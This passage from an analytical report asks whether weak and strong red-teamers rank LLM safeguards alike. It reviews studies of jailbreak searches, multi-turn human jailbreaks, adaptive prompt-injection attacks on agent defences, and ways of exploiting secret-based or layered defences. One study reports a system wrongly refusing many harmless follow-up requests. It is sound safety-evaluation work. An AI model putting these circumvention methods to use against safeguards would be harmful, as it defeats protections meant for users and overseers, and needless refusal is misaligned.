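Gemma and Llama 3.1 swap ranks. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severely harmful responses, which a single draw usually misses. The evidence for this reversal is modest. With 100 requests, a gap between 87% and 79% could be due to chance, and when the researchers gave the attack a different objective, it succeeded less often on Gemma than on Llama 3.1 at both budgets.

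The two protected models keep their order, but I don't think the single-response result ranks them usefully, because 2% and 4% are practically a tie.

With 50 responses per attack, attackers got harmful answers to about five times as many requests against the other safeguard as against Circuit Breakers. A developer who drew only one response per attack would have had almost no reason to prefer Circuit Breakers.

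In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested and ranked 30 image classifiers that their developers had hardened against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. They varied how much the attacker could change the image and how many queries, or passes through the model, the attack could use.

The ranking of classifiers depended heavily on how much an attack was allowed to change an image. When the researchers limited the overall size of the change, 17 of the 20 classifiers for one set of images moved at least five places as the limit varied. When they limited the largest change to any one value in the image, all 10 classifiers for a second set moved at least two places. The number of queries had hardly any effect. Of the eight rankings, one for each combination of image set and measure of change, six kept the same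 order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The other two showed only a tie and some small swaps.

The second finding is encouraging for evaluators who can only run short tests, but it covers a narrow range. The largest query budget was only three times the smallest, and even the smallest was enough to run a carefully chosen set of strong attacks with full access to the model, so nothing in the experiment resembles a novice. The limit on changes to an image is closer to a rule about what the attacker may do, like whether a chatbot user can upload files, and doesn't measure skill either.

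Scionis and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the logistic model's assumption that skill is a single number. One classifier ranked first of 20 when they limited the largest change to any one value, the kind of attack its developers had trained it to resist. It ranked 13th, 14th and 16th when they limited the size of the change by three other measures. An attacker may likewise be good at persuasion and bad at programming. If one safeguard fails against persuasion and another against programming, two equally skilled attackers can rank them in opposite orders.

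### A comparison that more effort cannot reverse

In one situation, a test with few queries is enough to rank two defences. Scionis and colleagues describe a developer who has tested an established defence with the full query budget and a new candidate with only the smallest. If the candidate already does worse than the established defence, the developer can reject it without further testing, because extra queries can only reveal more weaknesses in it.

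If experts get past one safeguard less often than novices get past another, the first is better at both skill levels and every level between them, provided that stronger attackers succeed at least as often as weaker ones. Suppose novices get past a new safeguard 30% of the time, while experts get past the old one only 12% of the time. Experts would then get past the new safeguard at least 30% of the time, and novices would get past the old one at most 12% of the time. The old safeguard is therefore better against any mix of these attackers. The developer still has to pay experts, but only to test the old safeguard.

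The rule often does not determine which safeguard ranks higher. In the example of A and B, novices get past B 18% of the time and experts get past A 88% of the time, so the developer would have to test both with experts.

### Attackers who choose their target

Strong attackers also choose different targets from weak ones. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, compared an optimising attacker, who sees the defences and hits the most valuable undefended target, with one who strikes at random. They measured "defensibility", which is the value that survives an attack with the defence minus the value that survives without it, as a share of the total.

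One of their examples uses estimates of the yearly property losses that terrorism might cause in ten US urban areas. The losses total $719 million, including $413 million in New York and $115 million in Chicago. An optimising attacker with one strike hits New York if it is undefended and Chicago if New York is protected, so protecting New York saves $298 million, or 41% of the total. A random attacker hits New York one time in ten, so the same protection saves $41 million on average, or 6%. Averaged over every number of defended cities from one to ten, defensibility was 53% against the optimising attacker and less than 9% against the random one.

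So a system can be easier to defend against a cleverer attacker. This result depends on a few targets holding most of the value. Bier and Gutfraind also made up a list of ten targets with similar values. For that list, defensibility was 2.5% against the optimising attacker, who moved on to the next target, and 5.9% against the random one. Defensibility also measures the gain from defending a system rather than how safe the system is. With New York protected, the optimising attacker still does $115 million of damage, compared with an average of $31 million for the random attacker.

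Their airport figures can be used to show that the order of two defences may also reverse, though they don't make this comparison. One plan protects only Chicago O'Hare, which has 375,000 departures a year. The other protects the main airports of Houston, Seattle and San Francisco, which have 529,000 between them. A random strike on one of the ten listed airports disrupts 157,000 departures on average under the first plan and 141,000 under the second, so the second is better. An optimising attacker would hit Los Angeles under the first plan, disrupting 248,000 departures, and O'Hare under the second, disrupting 375,000, so the first plan is better against that attacker.

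Testers who work through a fixed list of harmful requests resemble the random attacker, because they spend the same effort on every goal. Some real attackers will accept any of several harmful answers and will look for the easiest. In the example of repeated attempts, the uneven safeguard looks stronger after 50 tries at every goal, with 10% of goals reached compared with 64% for the even one. But an attacker who knows which goals are weakly protected, and would accept any one of them, succeeds on half of all tries against the uneven safeguard and only 2% against the even one. The fixed list is a fairer test of the threat from someone who needs one particular answer, because that person can't switch to an easier goal.

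The analogy is limited because Bier and Gutfraind assume that protection is perfect and that the optimising attacker can see it, while someone attacking an AI system usually has to find the weak points by trial and error. Much of an attacker's skill lies in finding them quickly.

### When the order is safe

A ranking by weaker testers holds for stronger attackers, apart from chance, if the number of tries and the choice of goals match those of real attacks and at least one of these conditions is met:

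- One safeguard is better at every level of skill, from the weakest tester to the strongest attacker of concern.
- The curves cross, but too few of the testers and too few of the real attackers lie beyond the crossing to change the average. The ranking then holds on average, not in the worst case.
- The weak testers get past one safeguard more often than strong testers get past the other, and success never falls as skill rises.

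## Do weak and strong attackers agree when they test the same safeguards?

The success curves show when attackers of different skill must agree, but only experiments can show how often real curves cross. An ideal experiment would have novices, competent testers and leading experts attack the same safeguards, with the same goals and the same amount of time. Four studies each do part of this. In three of them, programs do some or all of the attacking, and in the fourth, the researchers compared only contractors' times.

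### The same techniques, chosen at random or by an expert

Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by a red-teamer, which amounts to comparing an unskilled attacker with a skilled one. Both sets drew on 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. The red-teamer favoured blocks with a good record and left out those likely to fail. Both sets had to cover 23 basic strategies evenly, so the red-teamer could not concentrate on the best one.

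The researchers screened the combinations because running every one on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much. In each risk domain, they first tested each combination on eight requests and kept it only if it succeeded on at least half. They then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, with the same threshold. They ran those that passed on the domain's full set of 72 requests to determine whether they counted as universal jailbreaks.

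| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random search and the expert's search ranked the models in the same order. The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok, and 26 times as likely for Gemini. The larger multiple for Gemini doesn't show that skill mattered more against it, because Grok's rate started at 6.3% and could not have risen 26-fold. Odds, meaning the share that worked divided by the share that didn't, give a fairer comparison. Grok's odds were 3.7 times Gemini's in the random search and 3.9 times Gemini's in the expert's. In the logistic model, equally steep curves keep a constant odds ratio, so the curves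 for Grok and Gemini look parallel, though each has only two points.

The rank correlation of 0.93 between the two searches' success rates adds little to this, because two models tested in five domains give only five comparisons between models. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between domains. If biology is hard to attack on both models, the two searches can agree on that without agreeing on which model is weaker.

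Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert strengthened attacks on the same weak points that random search had already found. Their design was unlikely to show anything else, because the expert could only choose better from the same blocks. A real expert can also invent techniques and revise an attack after seeing a reply. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because each one needs a resource-intensive search against the live model. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The ability to adapt could therefore matter most at the top of the ranking.

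The top two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both rank above Gemini against this kind of attack, but these results don't show which of the two is stronger. Finding nothing in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of anything up to about 0.3%. That is well below Gemini's 1.8%, but one of the two could still be many times weaker than the other.

On the leaderboard, random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In biology, however, the expert found ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. A developer who looked only at the random search total would conclude the newer version was worse, even though it had improved in biology.

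Timm and colleagues also used the random results to estimate costs for two attackers who differ in how efficiently they search. The efficient attacker gives each combination a quick trial and fully tests only the promising ones, while the wasteful attacker fully tests them all. The efficient attacker's median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, and the wasteful attacker's is $925 and about $3,300. Both would find Grok easier, but they would disagree about Gemini's weakest domain. For the efficient attacker, chemistry is cheapest at $307, just below explosives at $316. For the wasteful attacker, explosives are cheapest at about $1,900, and chemistry is third at about $3,300. Both sets of estimates are calculated from the same attacks, so they show only the effect of search strategy.

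FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the headline costs assume a low-effort attacker and that the leaderboard is "a floor, not a clean bill of health." That caution is right for the absolute figures, but the result for the ranking is more encouraging, since an expert with the same tools found far more jailbreaks and the order stayed the same.

### Attackers at 22 levels of skill

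Comparing two attackers can show that they rank safeguards in the same order, but not at what skill level that order might change. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using language models as the attackers. They trained 22 open models to stop refusing and had them attack 29 target models, including closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

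Each attacker attempted 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 tries at each. The researchers used four attack methods. In three of them, the attacker reads the target's reply and revises its next attempt. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept the highest success rate of any method. They measured skill by the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

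The attacking models' average success rose almost linearly with their scores. Success was most closely related to scores in social-science subjects, and less closely to those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. If the same holds for people, an organiser who grades testers by their technical credentials may be grading the wrong skill.

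For each target, the researchers fitted the curve

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) undoes the logistic function. This is the success curve from the previous section in another form. The attacker's skill s is logit(attacker's score), the steepness is k, and the difficulty is logit(target's score) − b/k. The fitted values of k therefore show whether the curves are parallel.

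They are not. The steepness runs from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Unequal steepness changes the order only if the curves cross within the range of skill that matters, and Panfilov and colleagues do not report how often that happens. Their tables contain enough to work it out for 22 open targets, by comparing the fitted success rates of the weakest attacker and the strongest. Six of the targets illustrate the pattern:

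| Target | Weakest attacker (score 0.15) | Strongest attacker (score 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 14% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 17% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 91% |

The two Llama models rank first and second against both the weakest and the strongest attacker, but the order of the other four models changes. Qwen-2.5-32B looks almost twice as strong as Mistral-7B against the weakest attacker, but does slightly worse than Mistral-7B against the strongest. The curves of Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-2.5-14B cross at an attacker score of about 0.40, well inside the range of attacker scores.

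The two rankings of the 22 targets have a rank correlation of about 0.88. Of the 231 pairs, about 200 are in the same order in both rankings and about 30 are reversed. Part of the agreement comes from four early Llama models that are much harder to break than the rest and take the top four places against both attackers. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.79.

The reversals are less alarming than their number suggests. In every pair that reversed, the fitted gap was less than 8 percentage points (fewer than 4 goals out of 50) against the weakest attacker, the strongest, or both. So in the fitted curves, no target was clearly better than another against the weakest attacker and clearly worse against the strongest. The curves are also rough summaries that explain between 41% and 81% of the variation in the transformed success rates. With more data, some reversals would probably disappear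 and new ones would appear.

Some pairs of models differ so much that a more skilled attacker would not reverse their order. By the fitted curves, even the strongest attacker succeeds on only 10% of goals against Llama-2-13B, while the weakest succeeds on 28% against Qwen-2.5-14B. Llama-2-13B would rank as more resistant under any mix of these attackers. The curves fit the Llama 2 models poorly, but the gap is wide enough that some error would not change the order.

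A weak attacker sometimes separates safeguards better than a strong one. The strongest attacker succeeds on at least 90% of goals against each of the last four targets in the table, so only a few goals separate them, while the weakest attacker's success rates on the same four span 18 percentage points. Attackers distinguish safeguards best when they succeed only some of the time against each one, and a very strong attacker can fail to do that as easily as a very weak one.

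The study's measure of skill also has a problem. The four attack methods ranked differently across targets, and two of them did worse overall but better against the more robust models. Keeping only the best result for each attacker-target pair hides this, and an attacker who knew a single method would have produced a different set of curves. The weakest attackers also did not run every method, so the strong attackers' advantage may come partly from having more methods to choose from. When the researchers repeated one method on a second set of 50 harmful requests, every attacker did better and the curves became steeper. The steepness of a target's curve therefore depends on the method and requests as well as the target, and the points where curves cross may move when any of these changes.

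Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to break. With the four early Llama models excluded, capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target. Davies, reporting on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, gives a figure of only about 10% for a similar relationship, and credits gains in safety to engineering effort rather than increased intelligence. The figures probably differ because Panfilov and colleagues mostly attacked open models with no separate filters, all running under the same safety instructions, so there was little engineering to vary. Capability scores can't replace attack tests when developers have built very different safeguards around their models.

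### An attacker who only asks

The least skilled attacker possible types a harmful request in plain words and gives up if the model refuses. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this attacker's ranking of models predicts a powerful attacker's ranking. (The study on drawing 1 or 50 responses is separate but has the same lead author.) The powerful attacker combined six automated methods and made 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. A request counted as breached if any attempt succeeded. The researchers ran this attack on 33 open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for a total of more than 7 million attempts.

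Across model families, plain asking usually succeeded on less than 5% of requests, except against models that the powerful attacker could break almost every time. Yet its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the powerful attacker's. The researchers also report a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, leaving ties aside, the two attackers agreed on about 92% of pairs.

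Beyer and colleagues also tried two stronger shortcuts, one that interferes with the start of the model's reply and one that interferes with its internal representation of the request. Both often got many more harmful answers than plain asking did, but their rankings agreed less well with the powerful attacker's, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. Plain asking ranked these models well, and better than either shortcut, even though it had the lowest success rate. It would still be a very poor way to estimate how often a determined attacker gets through. This is the clearest support in any of these studies for treating ranking models and estimating that rate as separate uses of a red-team result.

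Plain asking also took only about a second per request, while the six methods took an average of 29 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. A developer who wants to compare dozens of training runs could use plain asking to choose a few for stronger attacks. The researchers tried something like this by training one model against harmful requests for different numbers of steps, and found that plain asking tracked the resulting changes in robustness.

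There are two reasons not to expect a correlation of 0.94 elsewhere. First, the 33 models ranged from nearly defenceless to specially hardened, and models that differ this much are easier to rank than several good safeguards. Second, the test needs enough requests. With fewer than about 50, plain asking ranked the models less accurately than one of the stronger shortcuts did, because it recorded no successes against many robust models. If a model answers 0.5% of plain requests, a test with 50 requests has a 78% chance of recording no successes, and a test with 300 still has a 22% chance.

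The problem grows as safeguards improve. If two models answer 0.1% and 0.2% of plain requests, a tester would need to send each model about 8,000 requests to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly.

This happened with leading models in FAR.AI's data. Before using any jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues put each of their 360 requests to each model ten times and counted the requests that the model answered at least once. Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Plain asking thus identified Grok as the weakest, as both searches did. It did not reverse the order of the models, but it tied Gemini with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the expert later found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

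### Contractors with and without a better tool

An earlier experiment used human attackers throughout. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to build a filter that would almost never fail. The task was deliberately simple. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would let through. The researchers then added the successful attacks to the classifier's training data, a technique called adversarial training, and measured whether the new version was harder to beat.

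The contractors attacked four versions in the main test. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version without saying which it was, and over 14 days every contractor spent at least three days on each. The researchers gave each version roughly equal working time instead of collecting an equal number of attacks. They worried that equal numbers would distort the result if some contractors were relatively better against one version than another. Other contractors checked that each successful attack described an injury.

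All the contractors in this test had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested the first and last versions both with and without the tool. The table gives the average time to a successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
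| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 |

The tool made contractors about one and a half times as fast against both versions, so the absolute times changed, but the versions kept their order and nearly the same ratio of times. The argument for non-expert attackers predicts this result if the tool is a stand-in for skill. Ordinary use could not rank the versions, because every version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 story continuations that nobody had written as attacks.

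But the tool covered a small range of attacker skill. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only hinted at. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently.

A few months later, the project's lead author published a much less positive assessment under the name dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool to write, in only about 40 minutes, a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The fully trained classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to let it through. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, and concluded that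 it was not robust.

The contractors' ranking may still have been right. dmz gives no matching time for a blatant failure against the first version, so nobody can tell from the 40 minutes whether adversarial training helped against the researchers' attacks, made no difference or made things worse. The contractors established that the trained version was harder to beat for people attacking in the style it had trained on. They also had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which narrowed the test further. dmz does not blame them for the borderline cases that followed. Testers and researchers looking for different kinds of failure can disagree about a safeguard even if they are equally skilled.

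Safeguards have changed much since then. Redwood's classifier was a single small model that did not learn to recognise most of the attacks in its own training data. Timm and colleagues attribute today's most robust safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Contractors like Redwood's would now probably find few or no successful attacks against the strongest systems. They might also rank the wrong layer of safeguards. According to Davies, testers needed 5 hours to obtain help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a tester with an hour would compare the general safeguards and never reach the ones that protect against the gravest harm.

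### How far the agreement reaches

There is good evidence that attackers of low to moderate skill usually rank safeguards the same way when the safeguards differ widely. Plain asking and six combined attack methods gave the same order for about 92% of pairs of small open models, and the fitted curves for the weakest and strongest model attackers give the same order for about 87% of pairs. These figures come from different models and methods, so they may be close by coincidence, but both suggest that a developer can trust weak testers to pick out a bad safeguard. Weak testers are much less useful for choosing between two good safeguards, because they may not find failures in either.

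The strongest attackers in these studies were experts recombining known techniques, or a 72-billion-parameter model revising its attempts up to 25 times. Nobody spent days developing a new attack for each of the safeguards being compared. Some attackers do work that way, and their results can differ from those of less persistent testers, as they did for Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

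## Which safeguards look stronger to weak attackers than they are?

Researchers who design an attack for a specific safeguard usually report that it succeeds far more often than earlier attacks did. This shows that earlier testers overestimated the safeguard, but not that they ranked it wrongly, because they may have overestimated its rivals by just as much. Safeguards are especially likely to fall in the ranking under stronger attacks if they work by recognising known attacks, depend on a secret, check messages one at a time or consist of several layers.

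### Lower scores in the same order

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reports an audit that tested two network defenders, H-MARL and KEEP, against the same two attackers. The benchmark deducts points for damage to a simulated office network, so a score closer to zero is better. Changing the attacker lowered H-MARL's score from −136 to −843 and KEEP's from −187 to −1,116. Each defender lost about six times as many points as before, but H-MARL still scored better than KEEP.

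The new attacker can take the same actions as the standard one, but it takes control of machines faster and spends more of its time doing damage. It also separated the two defenders more clearly, by 273 points instead of 51. The benchmark deducts a point for every repair a defender orders, and these deductions account for 40 of the 51 points but only about 33 of the 273. The standard attacker therefore produced the right ranking mostly because H-MARL orders fewer repairs. The other 11 points of the gap under that attacker could be chance.

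Xu, Cheng and colleagues (*ASTRA*, 2025) report an even larger change. They entered ASTRA, a program that attacks AI coding assistants, in tournaments against teams of defenders. One task was to get an assistant to give guidance that would help with malicious hacking. After they redesigned ASTRA, its success rate against a team called Blue-C rose from 22% in the second tournament to over 90% in the third.

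The redesign may not explain the whole rise. Blue-C was anonymous, and the researchers identified it in the third tournament by the wording of its refusals. The wording is evidence that the team was the same, but the team may have changed its safeguards, since competitors had good reason to improve theirs between rounds. In a second task, where attackers tried to get insecure code out of the assistant, the success rate against Blue-C fell by about 20%. Xu and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to errors by the program that judged the answers.

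Even if Blue-C changed nothing, the jump from 22% to over 90% is a change in one team's result. The ranking would change only if Blue-C fell behind a team it had previously beaten. On the insecure-code task, Xu and colleagues report the biggest gains against teams that had looked strong. That narrows the gaps between teams and makes a change in ranking more likely, but doesn't prove one.

A more controlled experiment in the same paper found that weakening the attacker did not change which safeguard ranked higher. The researchers removed one component of ASTRA at a time and ran each weakened version against a Circuit Breakers model and a filter called Llama Guard. The complete attacker succeeded 90% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 60% against Llama Guard. The three weakened versions succeeded 70%, 54% and 45% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and 40%, 39% and 38% against Llama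 Guard. Llama Guard blocked more attacks every time, but its lead shrank from 30 points to less than 10, so a weak tester would need many more attempts to be sure which safeguard was stronger.

### Safeguards that recognise known attacks

Developers often train filters on collections of published attacks, so testers who copy attacks from the same collections will overrate those filters. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama Guard blocked 76% of plain harmful requests, but 83% to 95% when the same kind of request used one of four published jailbreak techniques. The researchers say this is because developers had trained such filters on these techniques. A tester who copied one of the four would therefore do worse against this filter than a tester who simply asked. Some of the safest comparisons between weak and strong testers assume that success never falls as skill rises, and this result contradicts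 that assumption.

The choice of technique also decided which safeguard looked better. Xu and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a general-purpose model instructed to check each request for harmful intent. With one technique, Llama Guard blocked 93% of requests and the general model 9%. With another, Llama Guard blocked 64% and the general model 73%. Across ten comparisons, one with plain requests and nine with different techniques, Llama Guard did better in four and the general model in six. A tester who knows only one or two techniques could confidently rank either safeguard first.

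*The Attacker Moves Second* is the broadest comparison of fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to a particular safeguard. A team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

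Several of these results can't be used to rank defences because the attacks almost always succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% of goals against a defence called RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against one called StruQ. Circuit Breakers had been the strongest of the four models that Beyer and colleagues tested, with an attack success rate of at most 11%. The other three models weren't tested against the new attack, so the rise to 100% doesn't show whether the order of the four would change. The researchers who ran the adaptive attacks warn against comparing their figures across defences, because they used different tests for each.

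They did, however, test seven add-on defences on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, in which an AI agent carries out office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. They used 80 scenarios and two attacks, one fixed and one adaptive. The fixed attack was a template supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive attack used a program to search for instructions that worked, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Each cell below gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the adaptive attack's, in per cent.

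| Safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 | 0 → 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 | 0 → 49 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 | 0 → 71 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 | 0 → 56 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 | 0 → 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 | 0 → 75 |
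| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 | 0 → 69 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 | 0 → 47 |

The rank correlation between the fixed attack's ordering of the seven safeguards and the search's is 0.74 on Gemini, 0.34 on Meta SecAlign and 0.20 on Llama. A random ordering of seven items would reach about 0.71 one time in twenty, so only the Gemini figure is much better than chance. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, so its results give no ranking, although the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across the safeguards.

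Most of the agreement comes from PIGuard, a filter that ranked first or joint first on the other three models under both attacks. Without PIGuard, the correlations fall to 0.60 on Gemini, about zero on Meta SecAlign and −0.29 on Llama. The fixed attack therefore identified the best safeguard on those models but was close to useless for ranking the rest. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

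Model Armor, a filter sold by Google, is the clearest example of a safeguard that ranked too low under the weak attack. On Llama, it ranked sixth of seven under the fixed attack, behind Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Under the search, it ranked second. The search succeeded 82% of the time against Model Armor and 100% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching. But the two were only 8 points apart under the fixed attack, or about six scenarios, which could be chance. Every pair of safeguards that changed places was within 10 points under the fixed attack, so a careful tester would have called these pairs ties instead of ranking them.

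Rankings also show false reversals when an attack succeeds in nearly every scenario. On Llama, neither attack can reliably rank five of the seven safeguards. The search succeeded against those five in 94% to 100% of scenarios, and the difference between 99% and 100% is a single scenario.

The fixed attack did much better at ranking the models themselves. With no safeguard added, it ranked GPT-5 Mini first, Meta SecAlign second, Gemini third and Llama fourth. The search gave the same order, except that Gemini and Llama tied at 100%. The models differ far more than most of the add-on safeguards in how well they resist the fixed attack, which fits the earlier evidence that weak attackers can rank safeguards that differ widely in strength.

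### Safeguards that depend on a secret

MELON runs the agent a second time on a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Its developers assume that the attacker doesn't know about the second run. On Llama, the fixed attack succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence, and 95% with a full description.

Attackers' knowledge of the mechanism changed MELON's rank as well as its level. At 76%, the figure with uninformed attackers, MELON would rank second of the seven safeguards on Llama, ahead of Model Armor at 82% and Protect AI at 94%. At 95%, the figure with informed attackers, it ranks behind both. The 95% figure is fairer for a published, widely used defence, since attackers can read about it. If a developer could keep the mechanism secret, the test with uninformed attackers would be more accurate.

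A secret can also make a safeguard fail suddenly as attacks improve. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, hides a key in a test question and rejects any input that stops the model from repeating the key. The researchers attacked it with a program that learned from each attempt. The program's scores stayed low until it had found and refined a few partly successful attempts, then jumped, so Data Sentinel's skill curve is steep. Against other defences, the program's scores rose more smoothly. A tester who gave up before the jump would overrate Data Sentinel by much more than the others.

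Some systems give away information that a better attacker can use. One stage of ASTRA analyzes the reasons a model gives for refusing and looks for mistakes in them. In two practice rounds, this stage raised the success rate by between 18% and 39% against two teams whose systems sometimes revealed their reasoning. Against a third team, whose system tended to keep refusing once it had refused the first request, the gains were only 6% and 7%. Testers who ignore the explanations will therefore overrate systems that explain their refusals relative to systems that don't. But in one round, the third team's system also rejected 51 of 122 harmless requests that followed a refusal.

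### Safeguards that check one message at a time

A safeguard may reject a harmful request in a single message but fail when a user pursues the same goal over a conversation. Automated attacks used to rely mostly on single messages, so tests based on them overrated such safeguards. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated attacks with human red-teamers who could hold conversations. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people worked separately for at most 30 minutes each. The automated attacks were the weak attackers in this study, since most of the people had already red-teamed several leading models.

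All four safeguards were versions of the same small Llama model. In the automated column, a request counts as breached if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Safeguard | Automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| CYGNET | 0% | 70% |
| RR (the method behind Circuit Breakers) | 8% | 52% |
| LAT | 10% | 75% |
| DERTA | 68% | 88% |

The three safeguards in the lower rows keep their order, but the gap between RR and LAT was only four requests out of 240 under the automated attacks. The human red-teamers succeeded on 57 more requests against LAT than against RR. A developer who relied on the automated attacks would have thought the choice between the two hardly mattered.

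CYGNET is the only safeguard whose rank changed, doing better than RR against automated attacks and clearly worse against people. Li and colleagues use this to argue that automated results may not predict results with humans. But they couldn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET because its developers had not released it. They took the 0% figure for automated attacks from the developers' paper, and they warn against comparing it directly with the human figure. For the three safeguards that faced both kinds of attack under the same conditions, attack success rates changed a lot but the ranking stayed the same.

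Ranking the safeguards by time gives yet another order. Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes against DERTA, 13.9 against RR, 16.5 against CYGNET and 17.3 against LAT. LAT ranks third by success rate but first by time. The averages leave out failed attempts, so a safeguard can look quick to break because only the easy requests got through.

Human testers with little skill may be better than a sophisticated program at finding weaknesses that follow-up questions expose, because anyone who has used a chatbot knows how to ask them. Letting testers hold a conversation helps more in finding these weaknesses than hiring more skilled testers who are allowed only one message.

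### Safeguards made of several layers

Suppose a safeguard has two layers, and an attacker gets past each with probability p, independently of the other, and so gets past both with probability p². Adding the second layer cuts a weak attacker's success rate from 20% to 4%, which seems to make the safeguard five times as strong. But it cuts a strong attacker's success rate only from 95% to about 90%, so it helps very little against that attacker.

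Adding a second layer to a safeguard can't make the system easier to break, so the pair will do at least as well as one layer alone against both weak and strong attackers. But the two groups can produce different rankings when the pair is compared with a different safeguard. Suppose a different single-layer safeguard lets weak attackers through 10% of the time and strong ones 50% of the time. If the pair lets weak attackers through less than 10% of the time but strong ones more than 50% of the time, it will rank higher in tests with weak attackers and lower in tests with strong ones.

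*The Attacker Moves Second* reports AgentDojo results in which an additional layer of defense looks much more valuable against a fixed attack than against a search, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Meta SecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore planted instructions, so combining it with an add-on safeguard gives two layers of defense. Averaged over the seven add-on safeguards, the extra training reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the search's only from 90% to 88%.

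The median number of queries the search needed for a first success was, however, two to six times as high with both layers as with the add-on alone. That is real protection against attackers who pay for each query or risk a ban, but a success rate measured after 800 queries does not show it.

Layers help more when they fail on different attacks. Meta SecAlign's training and several of the filters are based on similar collections of known attacks, so an attack that is new to one is probably new to the others. By contrast, the layered systems that Timm and colleagues tested withstood both random search and an expert's search. Weak testers may even underrate such a system, because if they never get past the first layer, they score zero with or without the second and can't measure what it adds.

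### Safeguards that look worse than nothing

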